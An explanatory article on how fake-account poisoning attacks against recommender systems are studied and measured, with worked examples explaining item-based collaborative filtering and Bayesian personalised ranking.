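# Item-based collaborative filtering and Bayesian personalised ranking as test cases for recommender robustness

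## Recommenders, fake accounts and how an attack's effect is measured

A recommender system selects a few items from a large catalogue to show each user, such as films on a streaming service or products in an online shop. Many of these systems learn from the recorded behaviour of all their users, so someone who opens fake accounts and fills them with chosen ratings may be able to change what everybody else sees. Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation since the early 2000s, and some test their attacks and defences on two well-known algorithms. Item-based collaborative filtering (item-based CF) recommends items similar to those a user has already rated, and computes similarity from who rated what. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) trains a model to score the items a user chose above those the user did not choose.

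### Ratings, clicks and the top-N list

Suppose an online bookshop has four customers, who have rated some of its novels from 1 to 5. A dash marks a novel that the customer has not rated.

| | Dracula | Frankenstein | Emma | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | – | 2 | – |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Cleo | 2 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | – | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A rating matrix is a table with one row for each user and one column for each item, and in practice most of its cells are empty. MovieLens-1M, a public set of about a million film ratings used in much of this research, covers 6,040 users and 3,706 films. *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a review of the field by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), reports that more than 95% of the cells in the MovieLens-1M matrix are empty.

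Collaborative filtering predicts a person's missing ratings from other people's ratings. Ana and Ben agree about Dracula and Emma, and Ben gave Frankenstein a 5, so Ana would probably like Frankenstein too. She is less likely to enjoy Persuasion, because the customers who love that book also love Emma, which she rated 2. The system sorts the books Ana has not rated by predicted rating and shows her the N highest, called her top-N list. If N is 1, the list holds only Frankenstein. Researchers usually set N between about 10 and 50. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) chose 40 after examining 137,991 searches on the MovieLens site, where the median user stopped looking within the first 40 titles.

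Star ratings are explicit feedback, in which the user states an opinion. Services collect far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases, which records what a user chose but not what they disliked. Researchers often make implicit data out of ratings, and Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One keeps every rating as a sign of interest, so Ana's 2 for Emma looks the same as her 5 for Dracula. The other keeps only ratings above some threshold, which removes Emma from Ana's row as if she had never opened it. Implicit data also limits the attacker, because a fake account can only interact with an item or not, whereas in a star-rating system it can rate one book highly and another poorly.

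### How fake accounts get in

A poisoning attack, called shilling in older papers, adds fake accounts with chosen ratings to the data a recommender learns from. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, say recommenders are vulnerable because anyone can register and rate. Fake accounts can affect real customers because collaborative filtering uses everyone's behaviour to make each customer's recommendations, and the algorithm has no built-in way to tell fake accounts from real ones.

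Suppose the author of a new novel, Gull, wants the bookshop to recommend it. She registers an account that gives Gull a 5, Dracula a 5, Frankenstein a 5 and Emma a 1. Gull is the target item. The other three books are filler items, which connect the fake account to real ones. For example, its ratings agree with Ben's on every book he has rated. Fillers also help the account pass for an ordinary customer's. The author can only add rows of her own, not edit the ones that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev wrote.

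The number and choice of fillers affect how well an attack works. Practical versions of collaborative filtering give less weight to a similarity based on only a few shared ratings, so Lam and Riedl had each fake account rate every film in the catalogue. This gave the attack its best chance of success, but they conceded that an operator could spot such accounts by looking for users with implausibly many ratings.

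It is hard to say how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory. Lam and Riedl cite two cases in which Amazon's recommenders were abused. They also searched MovieLens for shilling of new films, prompted by a long-standing user who was sure it was happening, and found none. Cheng and colleagues note that academic work still relies on simulated fake users because it lacks real data on fraudulent ones, so the figures in this literature describe attacks that researchers staged on public datasets. Attacks on real platforms also face practical obstacles. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *IndirectAD* that platforms limit how many accounts one device or internet address may register, and that a large stock of accounts takes money and labour.

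### What attackers want and what they know

The author of Gull is running a push attack, which promotes a target item. A nuke attack demotes one, for example a rival's book. Other attackers have no particular item in mind and try to make the whole system worse so that customers stop trusting it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates push and nuke attacks with individual sellers, and attacks on overall quality with the platform's competitors. *Spattack* (2025) describes push and nuke attacks as stealthier than attacks on overall quality, since the rest of the service keeps working normally.

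The attacker's aim determines which conclusions a result can support. Jia and colleagues built a defence that mathematically guarantees a certain number of the items on a user's list will stay there, however the fake accounts vote. This limits how far an attacker can degrade the list, but it does not cap the number of users who see a promoted book, a problem they leave to future work. A defence that holds up well against general sabotage has therefore not necessarily been shown to keep Gull off Ana's list.

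Attackers also differ in what they know. In the bandwagon attack, which Mobasher, Burke and colleagues describe in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, the attacker needs only a list of bestsellers. The fake accounts give high ratings to the target and to famous titles that many genuine users have rated. Lam and Riedl tested two attacks that use public averages. "RandomBots" draw ratings for the filler items around the average of all ratings on the site, about 3.6 out of 5. "AverageBots" draw them around each film's own average, which sites such as the Internet Movie Database publish.

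A better-informed attacker has all or part of the rating matrix but does not know which algorithm the platform runs. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers this realistic because attackers can scrape public profiles, whereas *Spattack* says it is often unrealistic to assume access to the complete interaction history. The attacker trains their own recommender, called a surrogate model, on the data and adjusts the fake accounts until the surrogate ranks the target higher. They then use the same accounts against the real system, hoping that the effect carries over.

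Jia and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, who knows every genuine rating, the algorithm and its parameters, and whose fake accounts can rate any number of items. Few real attackers have these advantages, but the researchers make this assumption because a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against every weaker one with the same number of fake accounts.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge mean different things in different papers, so comparing studies requires checking the assumptions in each. Xie and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the data but does not know the algorithm, while Cheng and colleagues use it for one who knows the algorithm but not its learned parameters. Mao and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has partial data and does not know the algorithm.

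### Prediction shift and hit ratio

Prediction shift is the average change in the target item's predicted rating caused by an attack. If $p_{u,i}$ is the rating the system predicts user $u$ would give item $i$ before the attack, $p'_{u,i}$ is the prediction afterwards, and $U$ is the set of genuine users under test, then

$$\text{prediction shift}_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\left(p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}\right).$$

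Hit ratio is the share of genuine users whose top-N list contains the target item:

$$\text{hit ratio}_i = \frac{\text{number of users in } U \text{ with item } i \text{ in their top-}N \text{ list}}{|U|}.$$

Papers often write it as HR@N, so HR@20 refers to lists of 20.

The two measures can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose the bookshop stocks hundreds of other novels and shows each customer a top-10 list. The next table gives the predictions for Gull before and after an attack, along with the prediction for the tenth book on each customer's list, which Gull must exceed to make the list.

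| | Gull, before | Gull, after | Tenth book on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Cleo | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Dev | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The prediction shift is 1.8, which is large on a five-point scale. But the hit ratio is zero both before and after the attack, and no customer sees the book. A second novel starts with predictions of 4.4, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 for the same four people, and an attack adds 0.2 to each. It then overtakes the tenth book for Ana, Ben and Cleo, so a shift one-ninth as large produces a hit ratio of 75%.

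Mobasher and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting both numbers, and add that an attack can also move the predictions of other items, which changes the score the target has to beat. Lam and Riedl found the same disagreement between the two measures in real data. They added 100 fake accounts to a set of 7,463 MovieLens users and pushed 22 films under item-based CF. The AverageBots raised the films' predicted ratings by 0.47 on average, and the cruder RandomBots by only 0.07. Yet the RandomBots raised the number of target films on a typical top-40 list by 229%, compared with 117% for the AverageBots.

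Before the attack, the typical list of 40 held 0.24 of the 22 target films, so even growth of 229% leaves fewer than one on the list. Lam and Riedl doubted that the gain would be worth an attacker's trouble, but they still advised operators whose systems mainly produce lists to judge attacks by what happens to the lists. Comparing item-based CF with BPR gives a further reason to do so, because a place on the list means the same thing for both algorithms. BPR's scores only put items in order and are not predictions on a five-star scale, so a shift of half a point has no particular meaning.

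### The size of an attack

The poisoning ratio is the number of fake accounts divided by the total number of accounts, fake and genuine. Adding 50 fake accounts to 950 genuine ones gives a ratio of 5%. Lam and Riedl used 100 fake accounts, a ratio of about 1.3%.

Xie and colleagues instead divide the number of fake accounts by the number of genuine users, and *AlignPoison* (2026) measures poisoned data as a share of the whole training set. Whether to divide by all accounts or only genuine ones makes little difference for small attacks, but it matters for large ones. For example, 20 fake accounts for every 100 genuine users come to 20% when divided by genuine users and 16.7% when divided by all accounts.

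A percentage also doesn't show how many fake accounts an attacker must create. Mao and colleagues point out that 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts, while 0.05% is 500. At 0.05%, their own attack had a modest effect on a set of Amazon book data, putting the target on the top-20 lists of 0.38% of users, while the rival attack they compared it with reached none. *CoSimRec* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for simple fake profiles that praise the target along with popular films. Against LightGCN, a recommender that works on the graph of users and items, these profiles gained essentially nothing for any of nine target films at ratios up to 15%, but showed a clear gain for all nine at 25%. The ratio an attacker needs thus depends heavily on how cleverly the fake profiles are designed, as well as on the dataset and the algorithm, so a claim that a recommender "withstands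 5% fake accounts" means little unless the attack is specified.

### Two ways of filling in the blanks

Most of the rating matrix is blank, and many different ways of filling it in would fit the existing ratings. An algorithm's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to generalise from known ratings to missing ones. Item-based CF and BPR make different assumptions.

Item-based CF compares items directly, assuming that a customer will like a book with a similar pattern of ratings to books they already like. BPR is a method for training models and doesn't specify the model's form, but studies that list "BPR" as a recommender usually mean BPR-MF, which uses BPR to train a matrix factorisation model. That model represents each user and each item by a short vector, perhaps a few dozen numbers, and scores a pair by the product of their vectors. These vectors are too short to record all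 the behaviour on the site, so the model has to learn broad patterns, such as a taste for Gothic fiction.

*Factorization meets the neighborhood* (2008), by Yehuda Koren, presents two branches of collaborative filtering as the more successful: those that compare items or users directly, and those that build a compressed model. Koren and Bell describe compressed models as placing users and items in one shared space. According to *Netflix Prize Summary* (2011), a set of notes on Koren's paper, direct comparison is best at finding very local links, for example that people who like X-Men also like Spiderman, while compressed models are better at capturing overall structure, for example that someone likes horror films.

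Fake accounts should affect item-based collaborative filtering and Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) by different routes, and some evidence suggests that an attack fitted to one kind of model works less well on another. Xie and colleagues built fake accounts on MovieLens-1M using a surrogate called WRMF, a matrix factorisation trained without BPR. The accounts raised the target films' HR@10 by 32% on WRMF but by only 16% on BPR. Both models compress users and items into vectors, so a change in the training objective was enough to halve the effect.

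An attack or defence that works on both item-based CF and BPR therefore shows a fair amount about recommenders in general, because the two generalise so differently that the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either. It shows less than Jia and colleagues' description of the pair as "two state-of-the-art algorithms" might suggest, because two algorithms do not cover the range now in use. Neither algorithm is safe from attack. Mobasher and colleagues found that item-based CF resisted bandwagon attacks fairly well but was vulnerable to fake accounts aimed at fans of one genre, and Cheng and colleagues saw a similar split between crude and tailored attacks on matrix factorisation trained on pairs of items. There is also little evidence that this pair is the standard choice. Jia and colleagues use exactly these two, but Mao and colleagues test WRMF and two autoencoder models, a type of neural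 network, and Cheng and colleagues test matrix factorisation alongside three neural recommenders. Neither of those studies includes item-based CF.

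## How item-based collaborative filtering ranks items

Item-based CF compares each pair of columns in the rating matrix and stores a short list of the most similar items for every item. To make recommendations for a user, it uses the user's ratings of similar items to score each item the user has not rated, then sorts the scores to make the top-N list.

Suppose the bookshop gains a fifth customer, Eli, and a fifth novel, Carmilla, a vampire story that only Eli has rated.

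| | Dracula | Frankenstein | Emma | Persuasion | Carmilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | – | – |
| Cleo | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| Dev | – | 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Eli | 4 | 4 | – | 1 | 5 |

Ana has rated Dracula and Emma, so the shop has to rank the other three books for her.

### Measuring how similar two items are

Cosine similarity treats each column as a vector with one entry per user and measures the angle between two such vectors. If $r_{u,i}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$, and a blank counts as 0, then

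$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_u r_{u,i}\, r_{u,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_u r_{u,i}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_u r_{u,j}^2}}.$$

Dracula's column is (5, 5, 2, 0, 4) and Frankenstein's is (0, 5, 0, 1, 4). Multiplying the entries pair by pair and adding them up gives 25 + 16 = 41. The vectors have lengths √70 and √42, so the similarity is 41 / 54.2, or 0.76. Only Ben and Eli contribute to the 41, because a user who has rated just one of the two books adds nothing to the top of the fraction. The same calculation for each of Ana's unread books gives:

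| | Similarity to Dracula | Similarity to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Persuasion | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Carmilla | 0.48 | 0 |

Plain cosine handles disagreement badly. Three customers have rated both Dracula and Emma, and each of them prefers one to the other by at least three stars, yet the two books have a cosine similarity of 0.44. Ratings are all positive numbers, so any shared rater pushes the similarity up, even one who loved one book and hated the other. Some customers also give higher ratings than others across the board. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001), in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, corrected for this with the adjusted cosine, which subtracts each user's average rating $\bar r_u$ before comparing:

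$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{u \in U_{ij}} (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_{u \in U_{ij}} (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{u \in U_{ij}} (r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}}.$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is the set of users who have rated both items. Ana's average is 3.5, so her 5 for Dracula becomes +1.5 and her 2 for Emma becomes −1.5. The similarity between the two books drops from 0.44 to −0.86, which fits the opinions in the table much better.

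Implicit feedback has no stars to compare, so the simplest measure is a co-occurrence count, the number of users who chose both items:

$$\text{co}(i,j) = |U_i \cap U_j|,$$

where $U_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$. Bestsellers co-occur with almost everything, so most systems divide the count by some measure of popularity. Dividing by $\sqrt{|U_i|\,|U_j|}$ gives the cosine again, now computed on ones and zeros. Deshpande and Karypis (2004), in *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, also tried

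$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\text{co}(i,j)}{|U_i| \cdot |U_j|^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the similarity is the share of item $i$'s buyers who also bought item $j$, which favours popular items. Raising $\alpha$ towards 1 penalises them. Values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well on almost all of the datasets tested.

### Turning similarities into a list

For star ratings, the usual score is a weighted average of the user's own ratings, in which more similar items count for more:

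$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i,j)\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in S} |\text{sim}(i,j)|}.$$

$S$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$ that user $u$ has rated. With the plain cosines, Ana's predicted rating for Frankenstein is (0.76 × 5 + 0.20 × 2) / 0.96, or 4.4. Her predicted rating for Persuasion is 2.6, because it resembles Emma far more than Dracula. Dracula is the only neighbour of Carmilla that Ana has rated, so her predicted rating for Carmilla equals her rating of Dracula, 5.0. Ana's list is therefore Carmilla, Frankenstein, Persuasion, and Carmilla is first only because of Eli.

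A weighted average is useless for implicit feedback. If every recorded choice counts as 1, the average is 1 for every item with a neighbour in the user's history. Deshpande and Karypis instead add up the similarities:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{j \in I_u} \text{sim}(j,i),$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items the user has chosen. Suppose the bookshop keeps only the 4s and 5s and uses plain co-occurrence counts as similarities. Ana's record then holds Dracula alone. Ben and Eli also chose both Dracula and Frankenstein, so Frankenstein scores 2. Carmilla scores 1, and nobody who liked Dracula also liked Persuasion, which scores 0. Ben, whose record holds Dracula and Frankenstein, gets 1 + 1 = 2 for Carmilla.

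The two rules rank Carmilla differently because it has only one shared reader. The average depends on how much Ana liked the similar books, regardless of how many readers link them to the new one. The sum grows with each link, so it ranks Frankenstein, which has two shared readers, above Carmilla.

### Shrinking similarities that rest on few raters

Having few shared raters is a bigger problem for the adjusted cosine. If only one person has rated both items, the formula gives exactly +1 or −1 whatever the size of the ratings, unless one of the ratings equals that person's average. Eli is the only person who rated both Dracula and Carmilla, and his ratings give them a similarity of +1.

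Most serious implementations therefore shrink such similarities towards zero. Koren and Bell multiply the similarity, which in their case is a correlation, by a factor that depends on $n_{ij}$, the number of users who have rated both items:

$$\text{sim}'(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}-1}{n_{ij}-1+\lambda}\;\text{sim}(i,j).$$

They give 100 as a typical value for $\lambda$, which means a pair of items with 101 shared raters keeps half its similarity, a pair with 11 keeps about 9%, and a pair with one keeps none. They justify this with a Bayesian argument. They assume that true correlations scatter around zero and that estimates from few raters are noisy, so the best guess moves closer to zero as the number of raters falls.

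The factor removes Carmilla from Ana's list, since its link to Dracula rests on one person. Frankenstein moves to the top. Its prediction is still 4.4, because all the other similarities in her table rest on two shared raters and shrink by the same proportion. But if a second customer who had never read Emma rated both Dracula and Carmilla, the prediction of 5.0 would return. With a single neighbour, the similarity appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average and cancels out, however small it is. Koren and Bell instead start from a baseline, built from the user's and the item's general rating levels, and correct it using the neighbours. They add a constant to the correction's denominator, which keeps the prediction near the baseline when the neighbours are weak. They found that this improved accuracy.

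Another common version adds a constant $h$ to the denominator of the cosine. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) writes it as

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{r}_j\rVert + h},$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is item $i$'s column. The constant matters most when the columns are short, so items with few ratings lose the largest part of their similarity.

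### How many neighbours to keep

The number of neighbours, $k$, controls how much weak evidence enters a score. Koren and Bell give 20 to 50 as typical values, but the best value varies a lot between datasets. Tuning in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) selected 20 neighbours for a book dataset and 250 for an Amazon one. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) searched from 5 to 800 neighbours and shrink constants from 0 to 1,000, while *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) searched from 10 to 200 neighbours and shrinkage between 50 and 200.

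Implementations also differ in where they apply $k$. Some keep only each item's $k$ most similar items in the whole catalogue, before looking at any user. Others keep every similarity and, for each prediction, pick the $k$ most similar items among those the user has rated. In the bookshop with $k = 2$, the catalogue-wide neighbours of Frankenstein are Dracula and Carmilla. Of these two, Ana has rated only Dracula, so her prediction for Frankenstein becomes 5.0. If the shop instead picks from the books she has rated, it also uses Emma and the prediction stays at 4.4.

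Schmidt, Prinz and Nitschke (2024), in *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit*, traced a gap between two widely used software libraries to this choice. They ran both with cosine similarity and $k = 20$ on four datasets and measured nDCG@10, which scores lists of ten and gives more weight to relevant items near the top. RecBole cut each item's list in advance and LensKit did not. When they made LensKit do the same, its score on MovieLens-1M rose from 0.226 to 0.259, equal to RecBole's. Cutting in advance helped on three of the four datasets and slightly hurt on the fourth, a sparse clothing dataset with fewer than two interactions per user on average. They suggest that the cut removes noise, since an item with nothing close to it in the user's history no longer gets a score from distant matches.

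"Item-based CF" refers to a family of algorithms. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) tests five similarity measures and several ways to weight the ratings. A study that reports an attack on item-based CF without giving the similarity measure, the shrinkage and $k$ omits settings that could change its result.

### Accuracy and speed

Sarwar and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 MovieLens ratings from 943 users on 1,682 films. They hid some ratings, predicted them and recorded the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in stars between the predicted and actual ratings. Adjusted cosine gave clearly lower error than plain cosine or correlation. Accuracy improved as the neighbourhood grew from 10 to 30 items and then levelled off, so they settled on 30.

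They compared item-based collaborative filtering with the older user-based method, which finds people similar to the user and averages those people's ratings. With 60 neighbours, the item-based error was 0.726 stars and the user-based error was 0.732. The advantage held across neighbourhood sizes and amounts of training data, but they acknowledged it was small. A variant that replaced the user's raw ratings with estimates from a regression did better on very sparse data, but with more data it did worse than even the user-based method, probably because of overfitting.

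The larger gain was in speed. A user's closest matches can change whenever anyone rates something, but the similarity between two items with many ratings changes little from day to day, so a site can compute item similarities in advance. Sarwar and colleagues showed that it doesn't need to store many of them. Storing 50 similar items per film, about 3% of the catalogue, gave an error of 0.738, against 0.726 with all of them. With 80% of the ratings used for training, a model that stored 100 similar items per film produced 21,505 predictions a second, compared with 550 for the full model.

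Mean absolute error gives little information about the quality of top-N lists, which Deshpande and Karypis tested directly. They used eight datasets, including mail-order purchases, department-store card transactions, film ratings and the skills listed on CVs, and treated all of them as implicit feedback. For each user they hid one item and checked whether it appeared in a list of ten recommendations. Their hit rate is the share of users for whom it did. It measures how well the recommender finds items people actually chose, unlike an attack's hit ratio.

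| Dataset | Ten most popular items | User-based | Item-based, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.131 | 0.281 | 0.271 |
| Mail-order products | 0.030 | 0.494 | 0.534 |
| Card transactions | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.162 |

Item-based and user-based CF performed about equally well overall, with item-based CF doing better on sparse shopping data and user-based CF on denser data such as film ratings. Averaged over all eight datasets, item-based CF with cosine similarity had a hit rate 1.15% below the user-based method. With the conditional formula and the best $\alpha$ for each dataset, its hit rate was 4.65% higher than the user-based method's, but Deshpande and Karypis chose those values using the same hit rates they reported, which slightly inflates the result. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the advantage was 1.1%.

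The item-based method produced recommendations 6 to 391 times faster than the user-based method, or 2 to 240 times faster when the time to build the model was included. Across all the datasets, it needed 17 microseconds for each recommendation, compared with 1,075 for the user-based method. Most pairs of items have no buyers in common, so the table of item similarities was generally more than 99% empty, whereas a few bestsellers are enough to link most pairs of users. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 improved the cosine hit rate by only 1.8% on average, because a ten-item list needs few candidates.

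Deshpande and Karypis scaled each item's stored similarities to add up to 1, which raised the cosine hit rate by about 2%. Without this scaling, rarely bought items that happen to share a few buyers have too much influence because their similarities are high. They also scaled each customer's row so that people with few purchases count for more, reasoning that someone who bought seven things probably has more focused interests than someone who bought fifty. The average gain for cosine was under 1%, and on some datasets this second scaling made the results worse.

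### Why its evidence is local

Item-based CF scores a candidate item using only its similarities to items the user has already rated or chosen. This is the method's inductive bias, and it is why Koren and Bell describe neighbourhood methods as local.

In the version of the bookshop that keeps only 4s and 5s, Persuasion shares no readers with Dracula, so it cannot appear on Ana's list. Indirect links don't help either. If a new book's only readers had also bought Frankenstein but never Dracula, it would still score zero for Ana, even though Frankenstein shares readers with Dracula. Deshpande and Karypis's method narrows the choice further by requiring a candidate to be among the $k$ nearest neighbours of an item in the user's basket, so a user with few purchases may get fewer than N recommendations.

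Locality also makes the method easy to update and explain. Koren and Bell point out that when a user rates another item, the system can revise that user's list at once from the stored similarities, without retraining, and can name the past ratings behind each recommendation. The method cannot recommend a new item until enough people have rated it alongside others. An attacker promoting a new item therefore has to use fake accounts to supply those shared ratings.

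The method also judges each pair of items separately from the rest. *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* (Bell and Koren, 2007) gives the example of a user who has rated all three Lord of the Rings films, which are so alike that the algorithm may count the same evidence three times. Deshpande and Karypis tried measuring a candidate's similarity to combinations of items as well as to single ones. This barely helped on the real datasets, but in one simulation of 5,000 customers who bought goods in sets averaging eight items, the hit rate was 0.570 with single items, 0.913 when the method could also use pairs, and 0.804 for the user-based method.

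Standard item-based CF does not correct such errors, because it computes similarities from a formula chosen in advance rather than learning them by checking whether they produce good lists. Bell and Koren could find no fundamental justification for the formulas in use.

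## How Bayesian personalised ranking learns to rank items

Unlike item-based CF, BPR trains a model directly on the order in which a customer's books should appear. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method for implicit feedback.

### Learning without recorded dislikes

If the bookshop keeps only the 4s and 5s, its data look like this:

| | Dracula | Frankenstein | Emma | Persuasion | Carmilla |
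|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | + | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Ben | + | + | ? | ? | ? |
| Cleo | ? | ? | + | + | ? |
| Dev | ? | ? | + | + | ? |
| Eli | + | + | ? | ? | + |

A question mark may stand for a book the customer would hate or one they have never noticed but would love. A model trained only on the plus signs learns nothing about how to rank books, because it can fit them perfectly by giving every book the same high score.

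The usual remedy was to replace each question mark with a 0 and train the model to reproduce the table. Rendle and colleagues objected that the four books the shop has to rank for Ana all now hold a 0, so a model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would score them the same. Models trained this way give useful lists only because the training includes safeguards, such as a penalty on large values, that prevent a perfect fit.

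BPR makes a weaker assumption, that a user prefers each observed item to each unobserved one. Its training data are triples of a user $u$, an observed item $i$ and an unobserved item $j$:

$$D = \{(u,i,j) : i \in I_u,\; j \notin I_u\},$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items the user has chosen. Ana supplies four triples, one for Dracula against each of the other books. Ben's two choices and three blanks give six, and the ten plus signs in the table give 28 in all. No triple compares two books that Ana has chosen, or two that she has not. The order of Frankenstein and Emma on her list is therefore left open, and the model has to work it out from other customers.

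The assumption is often false for a particular pair. Ana may never have come across Carmilla, in which case her blank isn't evidence of her taste. Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui (2021), in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, point out that treating every blank as a rejection disadvantages less popular items, since fewer people have had the chance to see them. How a researcher converts ratings also matters. If the shop had counted every rating as a sign of interest, BPR would train the model to put Emma, which Ana rated 2, above Frankenstein.

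### From the posterior to the objective

The "Bayesian" in the name refers to how Rendle and colleagues derived the training objective. Let $\Theta$ stand for all the numbers the model learns, $x_{ui}$ for the score it gives user $u$ and item $i$, and $>_u$ for the user's true but hidden order of preference. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the model's numbers, given the preferences:

$$p(\Theta \mid >_u) \;\propto\; p(>_u \mid \Theta)\; p(\Theta).$$

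Training looks for the $\Theta$ that makes the left-hand side as large as possible.

The first factor on the right is the probability of the observed preferences under the model. For a single pair, BPR computes it from the difference between the two scores:

$$p(i >_u j \mid \Theta) = \sigma(x_{ui} - x_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 for the observed item gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Rendle and colleagues assume that users act independently and that each pair's order is independent of every other pair's, so the probability of all the preferences is the product of the probabilities for the individual triples. The assumption about pairs can't be strictly true, since someone who prefers Dracula to Emma and Emma to Persuasion must also prefer Dracula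 to Persuasion. But the assumption makes the problem tractable, and the final ranking is still consistent because every item gets a single score.

The second factor, $p(\Theta)$, expresses a prior belief that the model's numbers are small. Rendle and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the prior into a penalty:

$$\text{BPR-Opt} = \sum_{(u,i,j) \in D} \ln \sigma(x_{ui} - x_{uj}) \;-\; \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2.$$

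The constant $\lambda$ grows as the prior gets narrower, so a stronger belief that the parameters are small gives a heavier penalty. Many later papers minimise the negative of this objective, which they call the BPR loss.

The objective closely resembles a standard measure of ranking quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For one user, AUC is the share of pairs of an observed and an unobserved item that the model puts in the right order:

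$$\text{AUC}(u) = \frac{\big|\{(u,i,j) \in D_u : x_{ui} > x_{uj}\}\big|}{|D_u|},$$

where $D_u$ is the set of that user's triples. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If a model placed Dracula above three of Ana's four blanks, her AUC would be 0.75. Training can't maximise AUC directly, because a tiny change in a score usually changes no pair's order and so gives no hint of which way to move. BPR replaces the all-or-nothing count with the smooth $\ln \sigma$, which rises whenever the observed item gains on the other.

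AUC and BPR's objective also weight users differently, because AUC averages over users while BPR sums over triples. Ben's six triples therefore count for more in BPR than Ana's four. In *VBPR*, a version of the method that adds product photographs, He and McAuley (2015) drew users with equal probability during training to bring the objective closer to AUC.

AUC gives equal weight to every position in the ranking. In *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, Rendle (2021) notes that moving a relevant item from position 1,000 to 991 raises AUC as much as moving it from 10 to 1. Only the second change matters to a shop that shows ten books, and an attacker measured by hit ratio likewise gains only near the top of the list.

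### One training step

With matrix factorisation as the model, user $u$ has a vector $w_u$, item $i$ has a vector $h_i$, and the score is their product, $x_{ui} = w_u \cdot h_i$. Training draws one triple at random, adjusts the three vectors involved and repeats. The adjustments are

$$\begin{aligned}
w_u &\leftarrow w_u + \eta\,\big(g\,(h_i - h_j) - \lambda_W\, w_u\big)\\
h_i &\leftarrow h_i + \eta\,\big(g\, w_u - \lambda_{+}\, h_i\big)\\
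h_j &\leftarrow h_j + \eta\,\big(-g\, w_u - \lambda_{-}\, h_j\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g = \sigma(x_{uj} - x_{ui})$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order. All three lines use the old values of the vectors. The update moves the user's vector towards the observed item and away from the unobserved one. It also moves the observed item's vector towards the user and the other item's vector away. Rendle and colleagues allow a separate penalty for user vectors, observed items and unobserved items.

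The pseudocode in the 2009 paper adds the penalty term instead of subtracting it. Followed literally, it would make the vectors grow at every step, contrary to the objective. The error comes from the gradient in the line above, whose first term has a minus sign that should be a plus. The pseudocode reverses the sign of the whole expression, which corrects the first term but makes the second wrong. He and McAuley print the rule with the right sign.

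Take a user with vector (0.5, 0.2), an observed item (0.1, 0.4) and an unobserved item (0.6, 0.1). The scores are 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 for the observed item and 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 for the other, so the model has them in the wrong order by 0.19. This makes $g$ = 0.547. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, each change is 0.0547 times a vector:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (0.500, 0.200) | (0.473, 0.216) |
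| Observed item | (0.100, 0.400) | (0.127, 0.411) |
| Unobserved item | (0.600, 0.100) | (0.573, 0.089) |
| Score of observed item | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Score of unobserved item | 0.320 | 0.290 |
| Difference | −0.190 | −0.141 |

Four more updates on the same triple would put the observed item ahead. The updates shrink as its lead grows. At a lead of 5, $g$ is 0.007, about one-eightieth of its value here, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change its parameters.

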